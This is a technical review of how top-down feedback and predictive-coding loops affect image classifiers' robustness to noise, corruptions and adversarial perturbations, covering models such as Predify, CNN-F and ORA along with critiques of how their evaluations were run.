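The networks with feedback and dropout had the highest entropy thresholds, which the researchers interpret as a more "cautious" strategy. But a higher threshold lets a network answer while it is less certain. The high thresholds may just reflect that the feedback networks' outputs generally have higher entropy on clean images.

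### When feedback helps during training

These tests all ran the feedback during recognition, but a network could also benefit from feedback during training and keep most of the benefit when the loops are off. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, found evidence of this in the feedforward network VGG16. They added lateral connections and three top-down loops between neighboring stages, then trained the network further on ImageNet with four rounds of recurrence. They tested it after its first pass, before any recurrent signal could take effect, and again after four rounds.

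They measure noise as the width of the Gaussian distribution at half its height, as a percentage of the range of pixel values. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, including results for networks with only one type of added connection.

| Network | 30% noise, first pass | 30% noise, four rounds | 50% noise, first pass | 50% noise, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 39.0 | – | 13.0 | – |
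| Lateral connections only | 40.4 | 41.1 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Top-down feedback only | 36.6 | 41.9 | 11.3 | 16.1 |
| Both | 43.3 | 43.7 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

With both types of connection, nearly all the improvement appeared in the first pass. At 50 percent noise, this pass provided about 96 percent of the total gain over VGG16, even though it uses the same layers and number of parameters as VGG16. Similarly, for images of vehicles behind other objects, accuracy rose from 34.5 percent to 50.0 percent on the first pass and 50.7 percent after four rounds. Against FGSM, it rose from 42.5 percent to 47.2 percent on the first pass and 47.9 percent after four rounds.

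Training with top-down feedback alone instead made the first pass less accurate than VGG16 under noise. Accuracy recovered only through the network's loops, and after four rounds it was about the same as that of the network with only lateral connections. So neither type was clearly better by itself, and the improvement in the first pass depended mainly on having both.

To see what had changed, Yan and colleagues looked for clusters of activity that corresponded to parts of objects, such as the eyes in a face. The clusters were about as important for recognition as in VGG16, but noisy image patches more often stayed in the same cluster as their clean versions. The researchers suggest that feedback during training directs the bottom-up connections toward these useful patterns.

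This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report results for a VGG16 trained for the same extra time without loops. Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the first pass got worse in the network trained with only top-down feedback.

The finding means that a network's first time step is a poor feedforward baseline if the whole network was trained with recurrence. A small improvement between the first and last steps could mean that recurrence helps little, or that training has already built most of its benefit into the bottom-up weights. Choksi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by freezing the original network's weights before training the feedback.

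### Sending the output back to the image

In *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2026), feedback runs from the network's output back to its input. At each of five steps, the network receives the image and a set of maps computed from its own previous output. The influence of successive steps decays exponentially, so the network's state settles instead of growing without limit.

On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the feedback model reached 41.8 percent accuracy without noise, compared with 36.3 percent for an ordinary ResNet-18. At the highest noise level, the figures were 27.8 and 26.0 percent. Calhas and Oliveira call the feedback model more robust because it did better at every noise level. But its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8, so it lost more accuracy to noise than the ResNet-18 did. They attribute the narrowing to both networks approaching random guessing,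 which is unconvincing because guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1 percent accuracy.

Both networks were trained on noisy images, so this experiment measures how well they learn from noisy data rather than how they handle unfamiliar noise. The feedforward network made only one pass, so the comparison does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated computation.

Their experiments on retinal images address both problems. The networks were trained on clean images. One control had the same number of parameters and made the same number of passes, but its feedback was set to zero after the first step. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which measures classification performance, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. C-RBP, another recurrent model, has only local loops.

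| Network | Gaussian noise | Speckle noise | Lower brightness | Lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| C-RBP | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.633 | 0.631 |
| Repeated passes, no feedback | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.643 | 0.626 |
| Repeated passes with feedback | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.663 | 0.648 |

The feedback model did better than its control on seven of the eight corruptions in the full test, all except Gaussian noise. The gains were clearest for brightness and contrast. C-RBP did better than the feedback model on both types of noise, but it also has about 13 times as many parameters. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of at least 0.012 for each of these models on clean retina images. On five sets of clean medical images, the feedback model and its control had almost identical average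 scores.

### Feedback from sound to vision

Feedback might be more useful if the higher areas have information that the image lacks. O'Reilly and colleagues suggested this when feedback in their LVis model completed hidden objects without improving accuracy. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues built a suitable test by combining images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits. Some images were ambiguous between two digits, and a matching sound indicated the right one. Other images were clear but came with a misleading sound that the network had to ignore.

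The networks have four visual and three auditory areas, all with local recurrence, and about 280,000 parameters. In the version modeled on human anatomy, visual areas send bottom-up signals to auditory areas and receive feedback from them. At first, the feedback only multiplied the activity of the visual units, so it could not activate a unit without bottom-up input, and the network identified 86.8 percent of the ambiguous images. Adding a weak signal that could activate units directly raised this to 92.8 percent.

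But a control network with the same connections between areas did about as well when all of them were ordinary bottom-up connections. Feedback mainly changed which sense had more influence on the network's output. When an ambiguous image and a sound conflicted, the network with humanlike feedback was consistently biased toward the image, while the control's bias varied more between training runs and tasks.

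The journal's reviewers focused on this distinction. One wrote that the study shows no performance gain from feedback that only multiplies activity, and that such feedback can even impair performance. The same reviewer asked whether the key comparison with the control would hold for a different number of processing steps, which Tugsbayar and colleagues had checked only for other networks. They replied that they were claiming only that feedback changes how a network processes ambiguous input, not that it performs better. The images were designed to be ambiguous rather than noisy, so the study is only indirect evidence about noise. Even so, feedback gave no clear gain in accuracy over bottom-up connections in a task where sound could resolve the ambiguity in the images.

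## Predictive-coding feedback added to a trained network

Top-down connections trained only to improve classification, as in the networks of Greco and colleagues, give mixed results on noisy images. In predictive coding, these connections have the separate task of predicting the activity of the layer below, and the prediction errors are used to correct the higher layer. If the connections have learned to predict the activity that clean images produce, they may bring the activity for a noisy image closer to that of its clean version. The right strength for this correction depends on how noisy the image is, which isn't known in advance.

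### Rao and Ballard's model

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard introduced this scheme in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex. The first level of their network has activity $r$ and predicts the image $I$ as $Ur$, where $U$ contains the top-down weights. A second level predicts $r$ itself, and $r^{td}$ stands for this prediction. The total error is

$$E=a\,\|I-Ur\|^2+b\,\|r-r^{td}\|^2$$

For each image, the network adjusts $r$ in small steps that reduce $E$. Apart from constant factors and a term that discourages strong activity, one step is

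$$r\leftarrow r+a\,U^{T}(I-Ur)+b\,(r^{td}-r)$$

The first correction makes $r$ a better predictor of the image, and the second moves $r$ toward the second level's prediction. The numbers $a$ and $b$ weight the two corrections. In the theory, each weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise in its signal, so the noisier signal has less influence.

Rao and Ballard wanted to explain how neurons respond, not to make recognition more robust. Some neurons in V1 respond strongly to a short line but weakly when the line extends beyond the region the neuron covers. In their model, the units that carried prediction errors behaved the same way. Lines in natural images usually continue, so the model's second level predicted long lines well, leaving little error, but predicted short, isolated lines badly. When Rao and Ballard disabled the feedback, 23 of the 28 units that had shown the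 effect lost it.

### The four terms in Predify's update rule

Predify, the software package by Choksi and colleagues, adapts the scheme to large image classifiers. It divides a trained network into blocks of layers and adds a top-down connection from each block to the one below. After the first feedforward pass, the activity of block $l$ changes at each time step according to

$$h_{t+1}^{l}=\beta F^{l}(h_{t+1}^{l-1})+\lambda d_t^{l}+(1-\beta-\lambda)h_t^{l}-\alpha\nabla\varepsilon_t^{l-1}$$

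The coefficients $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are single numbers that scale the terms, and they are separate from the connection weights.

- The feedforward term, $\beta F^{l}(h_{t+1}^{l-1})$, applies the block's original computation $F^l$ to the current activity of the block below.
- The feedback term, $\lambda d_t^{l}$, pulls the block toward $d_t^l$, the prediction of its activity by the block above.
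- The memory term, $(1-\beta-\lambda)h_t^{l}$, keeps part of the block's previous activity.
- The error-correction term, $-\alpha\nabla\varepsilon_t^{l-1}$, improves the block's own prediction of the activity below it. Here $\varepsilon_t^{l-1}$ is the mean squared error of that prediction, and its gradient gives the direction in which a change in the block's activity would increase the error most.

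The feedback and error-correction terms correspond to the two corrections in Rao and Ballard's model. The feedforward term is new, because in the original model the image affects higher levels only through prediction errors. Choksi and colleagues found that this term made training more stable. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the original 1999 scheme.

On a noisy image, the feedback and error-correction terms can work against each other. The lowest block computes its prediction error against the noisy image, so reducing that error can move the block's activity toward reproducing the noise, while feedback from above may move it toward a cleaner pattern.

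### One unit worked by hand

Consider a single unit that receives a feedforward input of 1.5, while the block above predicts an activity of 1.0. Suppose that both values stay fixed and that there is no error-correction term. With $\beta=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the memory term has a coefficient of 0.1. The unit starts at 1.5, and its next values are

$$0.8(1.5)+0.1(1.0)+0.1(1.5)=1.45$$

$$0.8(1.5)+0.1(1.0)+0.1(1.45)=1.445$$

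It settles at about 1.444. In general, a unit with input $x$ and prediction $d$ settles at

$$\frac{\beta x+\lambda d}{\beta+\lambda}$$

which is a weighted average of the two. The memory term affects only how quickly the unit gets there. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.6$, the unit settles at 1.167, much closer to the prediction.

Whether the pull helps depends on what the activity would have been for a clean image.

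| Coefficients | Settled activity | Error if the clean value is 1.0 | Error if the clean value is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\beta=0.8$, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.444 | 0.444 | 0.056 |
| $\beta=0.3$, $\lambda=0.6$ | 1.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

If the clean value is 1.0, the extra 0.5 is noise, and strong feedback removes two-thirds of it. If the clean value is 1.5, the prediction is wrong, and the same feedback adds an error of 0.333 to a correct input. The two cases are indistinguishable at the unit because the input and prediction differ by 0.5 in both.

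In a full network, the prediction comes from a higher block whose activity depends on the same noisy image, so it usually contains some of the noise too.

### Training the feedback to reconstruct clean activity

Choksi and colleagues applied Predify to VGG16, which they split into five blocks, and to EfficientNetB0, another feedforward ImageNet classifier, which they split into eight. Only the feedback connections learn, from clean ImageNet photographs without labels. The network runs once, each block predicts the activity below it once, and training minimizes

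$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{l}\|h^{l}-d^{l}\|^2$$

where $l=0$ is the image itself. The recurrent updates never run during this training, and none of the images contain added noise. If the time steps later remove noise, they do so only because the feedback has learned what clean activity looks like.

Training for a single pass also avoids unrolling a large network over many time steps, and it keeps the connection weights independent of $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$. Choksi and colleagues note that if training could adjust these coefficients too, it might set all of them except $\beta$ to zero, which would restore the feedforward network.

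In *Deep Predictive Coding Network for Object Recognition*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2018) described an earlier predictive-coding network that alternates top-down sweeps, in which each layer moves toward the prediction from above, with bottom-up sweeps that carry the prediction errors. They trained all the weights together to classify the image correctly after the last cycle, with no separate objective for the feedback. On four standard sets of small images, the network was always more accurate than a plain feedforward network with the same bottom-up layers, and it tended to improve with more cycles. These were ordinary test images, so higher accuracy on them would not show that the network handles noise better.

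Choksi and colleagues reran the code and found that the plain network was a weak baseline. Adjusting its learning-rate schedule raised its accuracy from about 60 to 70 percent. Also adding group normalization, which rescales groups of feature maps, raised it to an average of 72 percent. This matched the accuracy of the recurrent network, which did not improve as much when they added group normalization to it.

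The improvement with more cycles was misleading too, because it came from seven separate networks, each trained for a different number of cycles and tested only on its last one. Within a single network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at chance for the early cycles and rose only in the last few, while the total prediction error grew exponentially. Predictive coding requires the error to shrink gradually over the cycles. Training with a loss at every cycle gave good accuracy, but the later cycles then hardly improved on the first. Choksi and colleagues were proposing a rival model, but their evidence against the baseline is specific and convincing.

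Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, compared feedback trained for reconstruction with feedback trained for classification in a three-layer network. Feedback trained for reconstruction gave higher accuracy under noise. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because in the classification version the bottom-up weights were trained together with the feedback, over ten time steps, so they differed too.

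Predictive coding can also refer to a learning rule that replaces backpropagation, with no recurrent processing in the finished classifier. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses the term this way. At test time, such a network would settle into the same activity that one ordinary forward pass produces, so any robustness it has can't come from feedback during recognition.

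### Accuracy on noisy and corrupted images

Choksi and colleagues first set $\beta$ to 0.8, $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $\alpha$ to 0.01 in every block and added Gaussian noise to the ImageNet validation images. The table shows the percentage of images the network classified correctly at step 0 (the original network) and after 15 time steps.

| Standard deviation of noise | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
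|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
| 0.50 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1.00 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

VGG16 gained between 1.5 and 3 points under noise and lost almost nothing on clean images. EfficientNetB0 gained 6.6 points at the highest noise level but lost 1.9 points on clean images and 1.4 at a noise level of 0.5. This is the trade-off in the one-unit example, where the pull toward the prediction that corrects a noisy input also distorts an accurate one.

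To test whether the time steps remove noise, the researchers compared each network's reconstruction of the image with the clean original. At the highest noise level in the table, the mean squared error fell by about 6 percent in VGG16 but by less than 1 percent in EfficientNetB0, even though EfficientNetB0 gained far more accuracy. Cleaner pixels therefore don't explain much of the gain, and activity in the higher blocks may matter more. In every block of both networks, activity for noisy images moved steadily closer to activity for the clean versions.

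The results were less favorable on ImageNet-C, which Choksi and colleagues tested in an extended version with 19 corruptions. With the default coefficients, error fell for the four types of additive noise, but the mean corruption error did not improve. The feedback evidently helps less with blur or fog than with noise.

They then tuned each block's coefficients to minimize the classification loss on a few thousand images with Gaussian noise, which lowered the mean corruption error in both networks. In the first three blocks of VGG16, tuning raised the prediction's share of the weighted average, $\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)$, from 11 to 20 percent. In EfficientNetB0, the share ranged from 1 to 26 percent across the blocks that receive feedback, with no obvious pattern. The tuned coefficients also lowered the mean corruption error of a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already robust to the ImageNet-C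 corruptions.

Gaussian noise is one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the tuned networks had some exposure to the test. With so few tuned coefficients, they can't have memorized much, and the improvement on other corruptions suggests that the tuning generalized. But the feedforward baselines had no parameters tuned on noisy images. A fairer control would retrain a similar number of baseline parameters on the same images, for instance the scale of each block's output.

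ResNets were more difficult. The researchers found that feedback always improved accuracy under noise when they tuned the coefficients separately for each noise type, but they struggled to find one set that worked for all types, and there is apparently no generally good setting. Predify sets both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.3 by default, which would move the unit in the worked example to 1.25. Users must also decide where to divide the network.

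Feedback modeled on predictive coding has also helped with segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. *Deep Recurrence for Dynamical Segmentation Models* (2025) adds this feedback to a U-Net, a common segmentation network, and reports better results than the feedforward version on noisy images and with few training examples. The model needed two additional operations to keep the feedback loop stable.

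### The best amount of feedback rises with the noise

Alamia and colleagues investigated how the best coefficients depend on the noise. They used the three-layer network, a ResNet-18 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on clean images. They froze the weights and optimized only the coefficients, separately for each type and level of noise. For ResNet-18 they used all 19 corruptions in CIFAR100-C, the equivalent of ImageNet-C for the small photographs of CIFAR-100.

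The feedback coefficient rose with the noise level in all three networks, and the error-correction coefficient generally rose too. Removing the feedback term from the three-layer network lowered its accuracy at high noise levels. In the deeper networks, feedback was most useful in the lower blocks. Its coefficient was largest in the first or second block and close to zero near the top. This agrees with the virtual cooling results of Kietzmann and colleagues, although their network learned its feedback differently.

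A simple calculation shows why more noise should call for more feedback. Suppose the input to a unit has a random error with standard deviation $s$, and the prediction has an independent error with standard deviation $p$. If $w$ is the prediction's share of the weighted average, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2s^2+w^2p^2$$

which is smallest when

$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+p^2}$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the best share is 20 percent for noise of 0.25 and 80 percent for noise of 1. The balance in Rao and Ballard's theory follows the same principle. Real networks will do worse than this calculation suggests, because the prediction comes from the same noisy image and its errors will also grow with the noise.

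The gains in ResNet-18 were reliable but small when all blocks shared one set of coefficients. Using separate coefficients for each block improved accuracy by about 6 percent on average at the highest severity. EfficientNetB0 gained more than 20 percent under the strongest Gaussian noise and more than 15 percent under the strongest salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

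Alamia and colleagues also compared the three-layer network with four feedforward controls. One had the same bottom-up layers, and the other three had larger kernels, more feature maps or more layers. The predictive-coding network was more accurate than all of them at every noise level, so its additional parameters probably don't explain the gain. But the controls were trained only on clean images, whereas the researchers had tuned the predictive-coding network's coefficients for the noise used in the test. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of tuning for the test noise.

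### Choosing the coefficients when the noise is unknown

A camera in use does not come with a label giving the type and strength of the noise. One solution is to pick fixed coefficients that do acceptably in most conditions. With a prediction error of 0.5 as before, the expected squared errors are:

| Prediction's share | Noise of 0.25 | Noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 1.00 |
| 20 percent | 0.050 | 0.65 |
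| 80 percent | 0.163 | 0.20 |

A small share helps with both weak and strong noise but leaves most of the strong noise in place. A large share removes most of the strong noise but more than doubles the error when the noise is weak. A small fixed share will therefore tend to produce modest gains, like those of Predify with its default coefficients. Choosing the right share for each image might produce larger gains, like those in the study by Alamia and colleagues.

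The network could use the size of its prediction error to decide how much to rely on its predictions, but this cue is ambiguous. A large error may mean that the image is noisy and the network should rely on its predictions more, or that the object is unfamiliar and the predictions are wrong, so the network should rely on them less. A separate noise detector might work better, but a feedforward system could use the same detector to choose between classifiers trained for different kinds of noise. An adaptive predictive-coding network would need to outperform that system as well.

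Sagar (2025), in *DMPCN*, proposes a predictive-coding network that adjusts its feedback to the complexity of the input. Sagar emphasizes faster convergence and higher accuracy on four standard image sets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Complexity is different from noise, since a cluttered photograph can be free of noise. So this design shows that a network can regulate its own feedback, but not that it can find the right setting for an unknown corruption.

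How the brain solves the problem is an open question. Alamia and colleagues suggest that attention may increase feedback in noisy conditions, and that expectations about what is likely to appear could also contribute. In 2026, Guo, Choksi and colleagues' *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics* compared Predify's version of VGG16 with EEG recordings from 34 people. The participants viewed 121 images with occluded or deformed objects, which were difficult for AlexNet, and 121 easier images.

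The first three blocks of the network with feedback predicted the EEG signals better than the same blocks of the original VGG16, and the advantage grew as Guo and colleagues raised the feedback coefficient from 0 to 0.5. Between about 170 and 220 ms after the image appeared, the match was closer for difficult images than for easy ones. The last two blocks gained little or got worse. The coefficient that best matched the brain was thus much higher than Choksi and colleagues' default of 0.1. However, Guo and colleagues measured similarity to brain activity rather than accuracy, so their results don't show that the higher setting would make VGG16 more robust.

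### Adversarial perturbations

Choksi and colleagues tested Predify on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly at every time step. All the attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to make the network output one particular wrong class, and each image had the same target at every time step. They used the basic iterative method, which starts from the original image, and a similar attack, a version of PGD with random starting points. They also ran HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, on 100 images with EfficientNetB0.

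On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later time steps, although the trend reversed for some perturbation sizes. An attacker then needed only a slightly larger perturbation to fool the network. Because the black-box attack also became less successful, gradient masking is probably not the whole explanation, but a test of one network on 100 images is limited evidence.

Using only images that the network classifies correctly at every time step prevents changes in clean accuracy from distorting the comparison. It also excludes images on which feedback changes a right answer into a wrong one, and these errors matter to anyone using the network. A targeted attack also counts as a failure if the network outputs a wrong class other than the target. The results therefore compare time steps but do not measure the networks' robust accuracy.

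Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks "remain far from state-of-the-art adversarial defenses". They attribute this to not using adversarial training or attack-specific tuning, which they expect would help. That may be true, but adversarial training would also help a feedforward network. Croce and colleagues have since used stronger attacks to re-evaluate other defenses that adapt during recognition.

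The one-unit example suggests how feedback might offer some real protection. If the prediction stays at 1.0 and an attacker raises the input by 0.1, the settled activity rises by 0.089 with the default coefficients but by only 0.033 with the stronger feedback. However, the prediction depends on the same image, so an attacker with full knowledge of the network can try to shift the prediction too.

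Alamia and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in their three-layer network, using coefficients set by hand. They ran targeted attacks on the network unrolled over ten time steps and measured the median perturbation needed to fool it. Networks with strong feedback took larger perturbations to fool than the feedforward network did, matching an earlier result for CNN-F, another network with generative feedback. Error correction without feedback gave no protection, and adding it to a network with feedback slightly reduced robustness. Alamia and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors emphasize the adversarial perturbation, which the feedback was not trained to account for. Error correction may therefore help against random noise but hurt against an attacker, which makes it even harder to choose one set of coefficients for every situation.

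Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, instead put a separate predictive-coding network in front of an unmodified classifier. This network first settles with the input image held fixed. The image can then change along with the rest of the network's activity to better fit the network's predictions, and the classifier receives the altered image.

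The defense worked well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a very small perturbation that changes the answer. On CIFAR-10 images that the predictive-coding network classified correctly, the error rate of a convolutional classifier fell from almost 100 percent to 17.5 percent. Carlini–Wagner perturbations may be easy to undo because they barely cross the boundary between two classes. Against FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, the average error rate fell only from 76.1 to 53.2 percent, and Ganjidoost and Orchard describe the defense as ineffective against these attacks. Blurring the image also restored some correct answers, though usually fewer than the predictive-coding network did.

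Their attacks targeted the classifier alone, as if the attacker did not know about the network in front of it. This is a much weaker test than a white-box attack on the complete system, in which the attacker could choose a perturbation that survives the cleaning. The predictive-coding network also classified only 22.6 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the main result covers a small and unusual subset. On the images it misclassified, the defense was again much less effective against the FGSM-type attacks, where the classifier's error rate fell from 78.1 to 59.8 percent.

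*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 76.63 percent, without adversarial training. This was measured with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, in the version intended for models with random behavior. The network has an encoder with oscillating activity and goes through a training stage in which it learns to make predictions without labels. Predify's feedback works differently, by reconstructing lower layers to correct them during recognition, so the result would not support Predify even if it is correct. The encoder's repeated updates could also mask gradients, so attacks designed specifically for this network would be a more convincing test.

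## Feedback that reconstructs the object: CNN-F and reconstruction-guided attention

In Predify, each block predicts only the activity of the block below it. Other networks start from a guess about the whole object and generate the matching features or picture. If a network classifies a noisy photograph as a shirt, it can generate a noise-free shirt and treat whatever doesn't fit as noise. But if the object is really a coat, the feedback may reinforce the mistake, as O'Reilly and colleagues suspected of the feedback in LVis.

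### Self-consistency in CNN-F

*Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet et al., 2020) adds this kind of feedback to a convolutional network to make CNN-F. The model uses image features $h$, which are the activity after the first few convolutional layers, a label $y$, and latent variables $z$. The latent variables are on-off switches, one for each unit, that hold details the label leaves out, such as where the sleeves are on a shirt.

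The three quantities are self-consistent if each is the most probable value given the other two:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y p(y\mid\hat h,\hat z),\quad \hat h=\arg\max_h p(h\mid\hat y,\hat z),\quad \hat z=\arg\max_z p(z\mid\hat h,\hat y)$$

The features must also stay close to those of the image, since otherwise the network could settle on a consistent representation of a shirt that has nothing to do with the photograph. Huang and colleagues expect the first pass to satisfy these conditions for easy images, so that only difficult ones need the feedback loop.

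The probabilities come from a generative model that runs the classifier's layers in reverse, from label to features, using the same weights. Predify, by contrast, needs separate weights for its feedback. Huang and colleagues prove that classifying with this generative model is equivalent to running an ordinary convolutional network with modified activation and pooling functions. The proof assumes, among other things, that all classes are equally common and that the generated features always have the same overall magnitude. They added a normalization step to satisfy the second assumption.

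### One iteration

CNN-F starts with an ordinary forward pass, which produces class scores and a first setting for the switches. Each iteration then begins at the top and generates the activity of one layer after another:

$$g^{l-1}=W^{l\top}(z^{l}\odot g^{l})$$

Here $g^l$ is the generated activity of layer $l$, $W^{l\top}$ is the layer's convolution in reverse, and $\odot$ multiplies each unit's activity by its switch, which is 0 or 1. Generation starts from the scores for all classes, so an uncertain network generates a mixture of them.

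The generated features then partly replace the current ones:

$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,(g-h)$$

Suppose a perturbation has raised a feature from 0.5 to 0.9, and the feedback generates the correct value of 0.5. With $\eta=0.1$, which Huang and colleagues used for their adversarially trained networks, the feature drops to 0.86 after one iteration and 0.824 after two. Setting $\eta$ to 1 would replace the features completely, but small steps made training easier and the network more robust.

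The updated features go forward through the remaining layers, whose activity also moves a fraction of the way toward the generated activity. In this pass, the activation function depends on the sign of the generated value $g$ for the same unit:

$$\sigma(f)=\begin{cases}\max(f,0) & \text{if } g\ge 0\\ \max(-f,0) & \text{if } g<0\end{cases}$$

A unit with an input of −0.4 would normally output 0. If the feedback has generated −0.7 for it, the unit outputs 0.4 instead, because both values are negative. If the signs differ, the unit outputs 0 and its switch turns off. Pooling also depends on the sign of the generated value. For a block with the values 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.1, the network keeps 0.2 if the generated value is zero or positive and −0.5 if it is negative. The pass ends with new class scores, which start the next iteration.

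Training minimizes three losses at every iteration. The classification loss compares the scores with the label. The reconstruction loss, $\|h-\hat h\|^2$, compares the generated features with the image's own. A second reconstruction loss compares generated and first-pass activity in the intermediate layers, mainly to stabilize training. When Huang and colleagues trained on adversarial images, they used the clean image's features as the reconstruction target, so the feedback learned directly to undo perturbations.

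### Accuracy under attack

Huang and colleagues first trained small networks on clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing. CNN-F was more accurate than the plain network under both FGSM and PGD with 40 rounds. Its accuracy rose over the iterations, more so for larger perturbations. But the attacks were computed against the output of the first pass. Such perturbations will often work less well on later passes, so we should expect some recovery even if the feedback does not restore the image.

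The main results come from adversarial training. This table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a maximum perturbation of 8/255. CNN-F ran for two iterations, and its answer came from either the last iteration or the average over all passes.

| Attack | Plain network | CNN-F, last | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.09 | 78.68 | 80.27 |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31 | 48.90 | 48.72 |
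| PGD on the full loop | 42.31 | 49.35 | 55.02 |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61 | 68.75 | 71.56 |
| SPSA on the full loop | 66.61 | 51.46 | 58.83 |
| Perturbations computed on the plain network | – | 66.19 | 67.09 |

The lowest accuracy across all the attacks was 42.31 percent for the plain network and 48.90 percent for CNN-F's last iteration. On Fashion-MNIST, where CNN-F ran for one iteration, it raised the lowest accuracy only from 77.09 to 78.34 percent, or to 79.55 percent with averaging.

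The plain network has about as many weights as CNN-F but was trained differently. Huang and colleagues trained CNN-F to classify clean and adversarial images together and to restore clean features, whereas standard adversarial training does neither. A plain network trained to produce similar features for an image and its adversarial version might also have gained a few points.

### What the SPSA result shows

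SPSA is a black-box attack, so it should normally do less damage than PGD. It adds a small random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the losses on the two altered images. It averages these comparisons over many random patterns to estimate the gradient. When applied to the full loop, SPSA reduced CNN-F's accuracy to 51.46 percent, compared with 66.61 percent for the plain network.

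Even so, CNN-F is no less robust than the plain network. An attacker would use PGD on the plain network, reducing its accuracy to 42.31 percent, and all of CNN-F's figures are higher than that.

The comparison suggests that PGD worked badly on the full loop. PGD reduced the plain network's accuracy by 24 points more than SPSA did, and by 20 points more when both attacks targeted CNN-F's first pass. On the full loop, its advantage was only about 2 points. If PGD had kept even half of its 24-point advantage there, CNN-F's accuracy would have been about 39 percent, lower than the plain network's. This shows how easily a better attack could reverse the ranking, but it is not an estimate of CNN-F's true accuracy, because the advantage may not carry over from one network to another.

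The appendix has even clearer evidence. In one version of CNN-F, which generates features for an earlier layer, accuracy was 60.48 percent under PGD on the full loop but only 46.03 percent under PGD on the first pass. An attacker who knows the whole network can use either perturbation, so the full-loop attack should do at least as much damage. It evidently missed many perturbations that fool the final output. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the full-loop attack is weaker, because it has to approximate the gradients of the sign-dependent functions and pass them through a much deeper unrolled network. Both are known causes of gradient masking.

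Taking the lowest figure in each column can also overstate robustness. If PGD on the first pass and SPSA on the full loop fool different images, the model classifies fewer than 48.90 percent of images correctly under both. AutoAttack avoids this by counting an image as misclassified if any of its attacks succeeds. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, tested over 50 published models and almost always estimated robustness more accurately than the original evaluations. Independent tests of CNN-F with attacks of this kind are hard to find, so the 6.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 is best treated as unconfirmed.

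### Reconstruction-guided attention

CNN-F blends generated features into its activity for the image. *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2024) instead uses a reconstruction to select which parts of the image to process. Its model, ORA, first extracts features with an ordinary convolutional network. Each class then has its own slot, a group of units that can describe how an object of that class looks in this image, including its size or thickness. The stronger the total activity in a slot, the more likely the class. A decoder turns the contents of a slot into a picture.

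The feedback selects in two ways:

- **Spatial masking.** The decoder draws the object in the most active slot. Wherever the drawing is bright enough, the mask lets the image through, and it suppresses everything else in the next forward pass.
- **Feature binding.** Within each forward pass, the decoder draws the candidates for every class and compares each drawing with the image. ORA then weakens the connections from features to classes with poor reconstructions. It does this three times.

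ORA repeats the forward pass until the entropy of its class probabilities falls below a threshold or it has made five passes. Both kinds of selection operate only during recognition. During training, the model learns to classify and reconstruct clean images.

Ahn and colleagues tested ORA on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 types of corruption. They also report results for a subset of corruptions that mainly affect shape. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

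| Model | Feature extractor | All corruptions | Shape corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORA | ResNet-18 | 91.84 | 96.24 |
| Feedforward | ResNet-18 | 81.94 | 86.43 |
| ORA | 2 layers | 88.32 | 92.82 |
| Feedforward | 2 layers | 88.94 | 91.80 |

The paper mainly compares ORA with a ResNet-18 to the feedforward network with a two-layer extractor, since each was the best of its kind. ORA leads by 2.9 points. When both use the two-layer extractor, ORA has no advantage across all corruptions and leads by one point on the shape corruptions. When both use the ResNet-18, ORA leads by almost ten points, because the larger extractor made the feedforward network worse, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to overfitting. ORA's feedback may therefore protect a large network against overfitting to clean digits more than it improves recognition in general. ORA also has more parameters than the feedforward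 network with the same extractor (4.6 million against 2.8 million with the ResNet-18).

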